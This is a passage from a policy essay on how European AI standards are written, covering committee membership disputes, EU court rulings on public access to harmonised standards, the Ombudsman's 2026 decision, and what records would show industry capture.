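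The fastest documents in the table support the idea, because ETSI and NAAIMES both began with a text that a government had already written. The comparison favors them, though, because it leaves out the governments' drafting time and neither document had to pass the Commission's check against a law. Whoever writes the first draft also decides much of what the committee will argue about. NIST does take comments without requiring people to join a national committee, but countries that would have framed the subject differently may still resist an American agency's draft.

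The Commission could also write the rules itself, as "common specifications". Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw recommend this for digital standards that provoke serious political disagreement, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. They argue that well-resourced companies can otherwise shape the text to suit their commercial interests. Unlike a private committee, the Commission would answer to elected politicians for what it wrote. But it told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans for common specifications, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. The Commission may also be short of the same expertise. Its officials were able to review the drafts, but writing them takes more people and closer knowledge of how companies test their products.

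Frequent revision would make a slow first edition less of a problem. A committee can revise a Technical Specification without waiting for its scheduled review. In Europe, the Commission would probably have to check and cite each new edition, and it took three months to cite EN 18286 after adoption. A committee could keep the main text stable and put the fastest-changing material in a short annex, so each revision would reopen only a few pages. Annual revisions would also require the same experts to keep taking part, which is expensive for anyone without an employer to fund them.

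### Who sits in JTC 21

The standards bodies publish no list of members, so campaigners at Corporate Europe Observatory tried to work out who they were. They identified 143 participants and presented their results to the Commission around the turn of 2025. More than half of the participants came from companies or consultancies, 16 per cent from universities and 9 per cent (about 13 people) from civil society.

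The Commission replied that industry did make up the majority, which it considered natural for highly technical standards. It also said that the full list held more than 200 experts, so the campaigners had missed at least 57. If the list held exactly 200 people, the corporate share could be anywhere from about 36 per cent, if none of the missing experts came from companies, to about 65 per cent, if all of them did. People with a public profile are easier to identify, so there is no reason to think that the missing experts resembled the rest.

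JTC 21 then surveyed its own members, in a questionnaire launched in March 2025, and got nearly the opposite result. According to the Commission, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission's reply does not give the number of respondents, and members who care about balance may have been more likely to answer. The categories could also explain much of the difference. A consultant who works alone might tick "independent", while the campaigners would count the same person with the consultancies.

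Neither figure measures influence well. An expert who attends every meeting and drafts clauses affects a text much more than five who only joined the mailing list. The working group that wrote EN 18286 has a convenor from Small Business Standards, which represents small firms. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all the working groups, while the environmental coalition ECOS mostly observes. National standards bodies cast the formal votes, so a company can also influence a standard through a national committee without appearing in a count of JTC 21's members.

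Money affects who can stay for the whole process. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000 for all their standards work, of which AI is a small part. A large developer can assign an engineer to one AI committee for three years. The Commission lists the length of the process and the cost of taking part among the main difficulties for groups like ANEC and ETUC. A slow committee therefore tends to lose the people it most needs for balance.

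### What the courts have decided

The campaigners' legal argument rests on two judgments. The first began when the floors of a youth centre in Dublin cracked because the stone beneath them contained pyrite, which can swell. The builder, James Elliott Construction, sued the stone supplier. The case depended partly on a harmonised standard for such material, which the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice to interpret. The Court may interpret only EU law, so it first had to decide whether a standard written by a private body qualified. In October 2016 it ruled that it did, because the Commission requests such standards, monitors the work, and publishes the references that give them legal effect.

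In the second case, two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on the safety of toys. The Commission refused, because the standards bodies earn money by selling them. In March 2024, the Court ruled that people's interest in reading the law that applies to them outweighed those commercial interests, and that the Commission should have released the texts.

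The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, which should include EN 18286 since its citation in October 2026. It argues that drafts are not yet law because they have no legal effect, and that minutes and experts' contributions are not law either. It therefore says it must refuse requests for these documents to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests.

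The argument is stronger for drafts than for minutes, because a company that could download a nearly final draft might not buy the standard, but nobody would treat a list of members' employers as a substitute for it. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Only another lawsuit could settle the question for those documents.

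### The Ombudsman's decision

Anjinho opened the inquiry on 26 September 2025, and the Commission replied on 12 February 2026, enclosing a defence from CEN and CENELEC. The two bodies pointed out that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. They added that for AI they had gone beyond their usual practice by using a website, an online group and the ETUC newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers.

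The Commission added that industry has to play a central role because companies will use the standards and have much of the knowledge. It rejected applying its rules for expert groups, whose members must have no conflict of interest, because those rules would exclude everyone who works for an AI supplier. This is a good reason not to ban such people, but not to keep their employers' names secret.

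The public enquiry is a safeguard, but it comes late. By then the experts have spent years on the text, and commenters can see which option the experts chose but not which ones they rejected or why. When the standards bodies skip the final vote, the enquiry is also the last formal chance to oppose a draft.

According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. She also encouraged it to use its available means to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the decision two days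 later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The decision undermines the claim that the Commission has abandoned its supervision. It doesn't show that the committee is balanced, because the complaint was about the Commission's conduct, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside the Ombudsman's powers. Her suggestions to the Commission are not binding.

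### Do speed and openness conflict?

Consensus takes time, and every additional participant may bring another objection. The October 2025 measures gave up some participation to work faster, which is why the project leaders protested. Posting the minutes and a list of employers, however, would take a secretary a few hours a month and wouldn't reduce the experts' drafting time.

Openness could make experts less frank. In a closed meeting, an engineer may admit that her employer's testing is weak or accept a stricter clause than her manager would like. The standards bodies' code of conduct protects such conversations by telling participants who use information from outside the official minutes not to reveal who said it or whom that person works for. A committee could keep that protection and still publish a list of its members and their employers.

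The committee's own progress gives little support to the idea that broad participation causes delay. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning, and a small-business representative led the group, yet EN 18286 was the first standard to finish. The same group, under the same convenor, was also writing the risk management standard, and in November 2025 it was still working through requests to reconsider individual clauses of that draft. The difference is more likely due to the subject than the people, since every company can write down its responsibilities, but deciding which risks to other people are acceptable means deciding who bears them.

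### A record that would show capture

A list of committee members' employers can show that the committee is open to capture, but not that capture happened. To show that it happened, an outsider would need to follow individual decisions, including who proposed a change, who objected, and what reason the group gave.

Much of the record of how standards committees handle comments already exists. After a public enquiry, the responsible working group has to resolve the comments it received, and an ISO committee must respond to every comment on a committee draft. But CEN-CENELEC's rules keep working documents inside the participating organisations. Publishing the comments and responses, with each commenter's employer or funder, would cost less than any new form of oversight.

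Suppose a draft on red teaming stated that testers "shall" report the single-try success rate, and the final text changed this to "should". It would be fair evidence of capture if the record showed that three suppliers had asked for the change because the figure would look bad beside a competitor's, and that the group had accepted it over a patients' organisation's objection without giving a technical reason. The same change might be sound engineering if the group had explained that a single-try rate is misleading for an assistant that remembers earlier messages.

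Acceptance rates alone could mislead. Suppose a committee accepted half of all comments from companies and half of those from consumer groups. If companies sent 300 comments and consumer groups 20, the companies would have obtained 150 changes and the consumer groups 10. A strict standard doesn't prove that the committee was independent either, because large companies may welcome expensive requirements that smaller competitors can't afford. David Sacks suspects this is true of the regulation that Amodei supports. A reader of the record should ask who would pay for each requirement as well as how demanding it is.

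Decisions against its best-funded members, with reasons an outside engineer could check, would be the most persuasive evidence that a committee had not been captured. Texts from the small drafting groups deserve particular attention because fewer people wrote them and the wider groups saw them late. Each could be published beside the version the drafting group received, with the changes marked.

A European record would still be incomplete, because JTC 21 leaves some of its drafts to SC 42, including those on logging and on evaluating language systems. A consumer group that wants to influence those drafts has to follow both committees. No one who writes the ETUC newsletter could attend SC 42's meeting in Sydney in October 2025, and they pieced together their report from the documents. Outsiders have even less information about Part 7.
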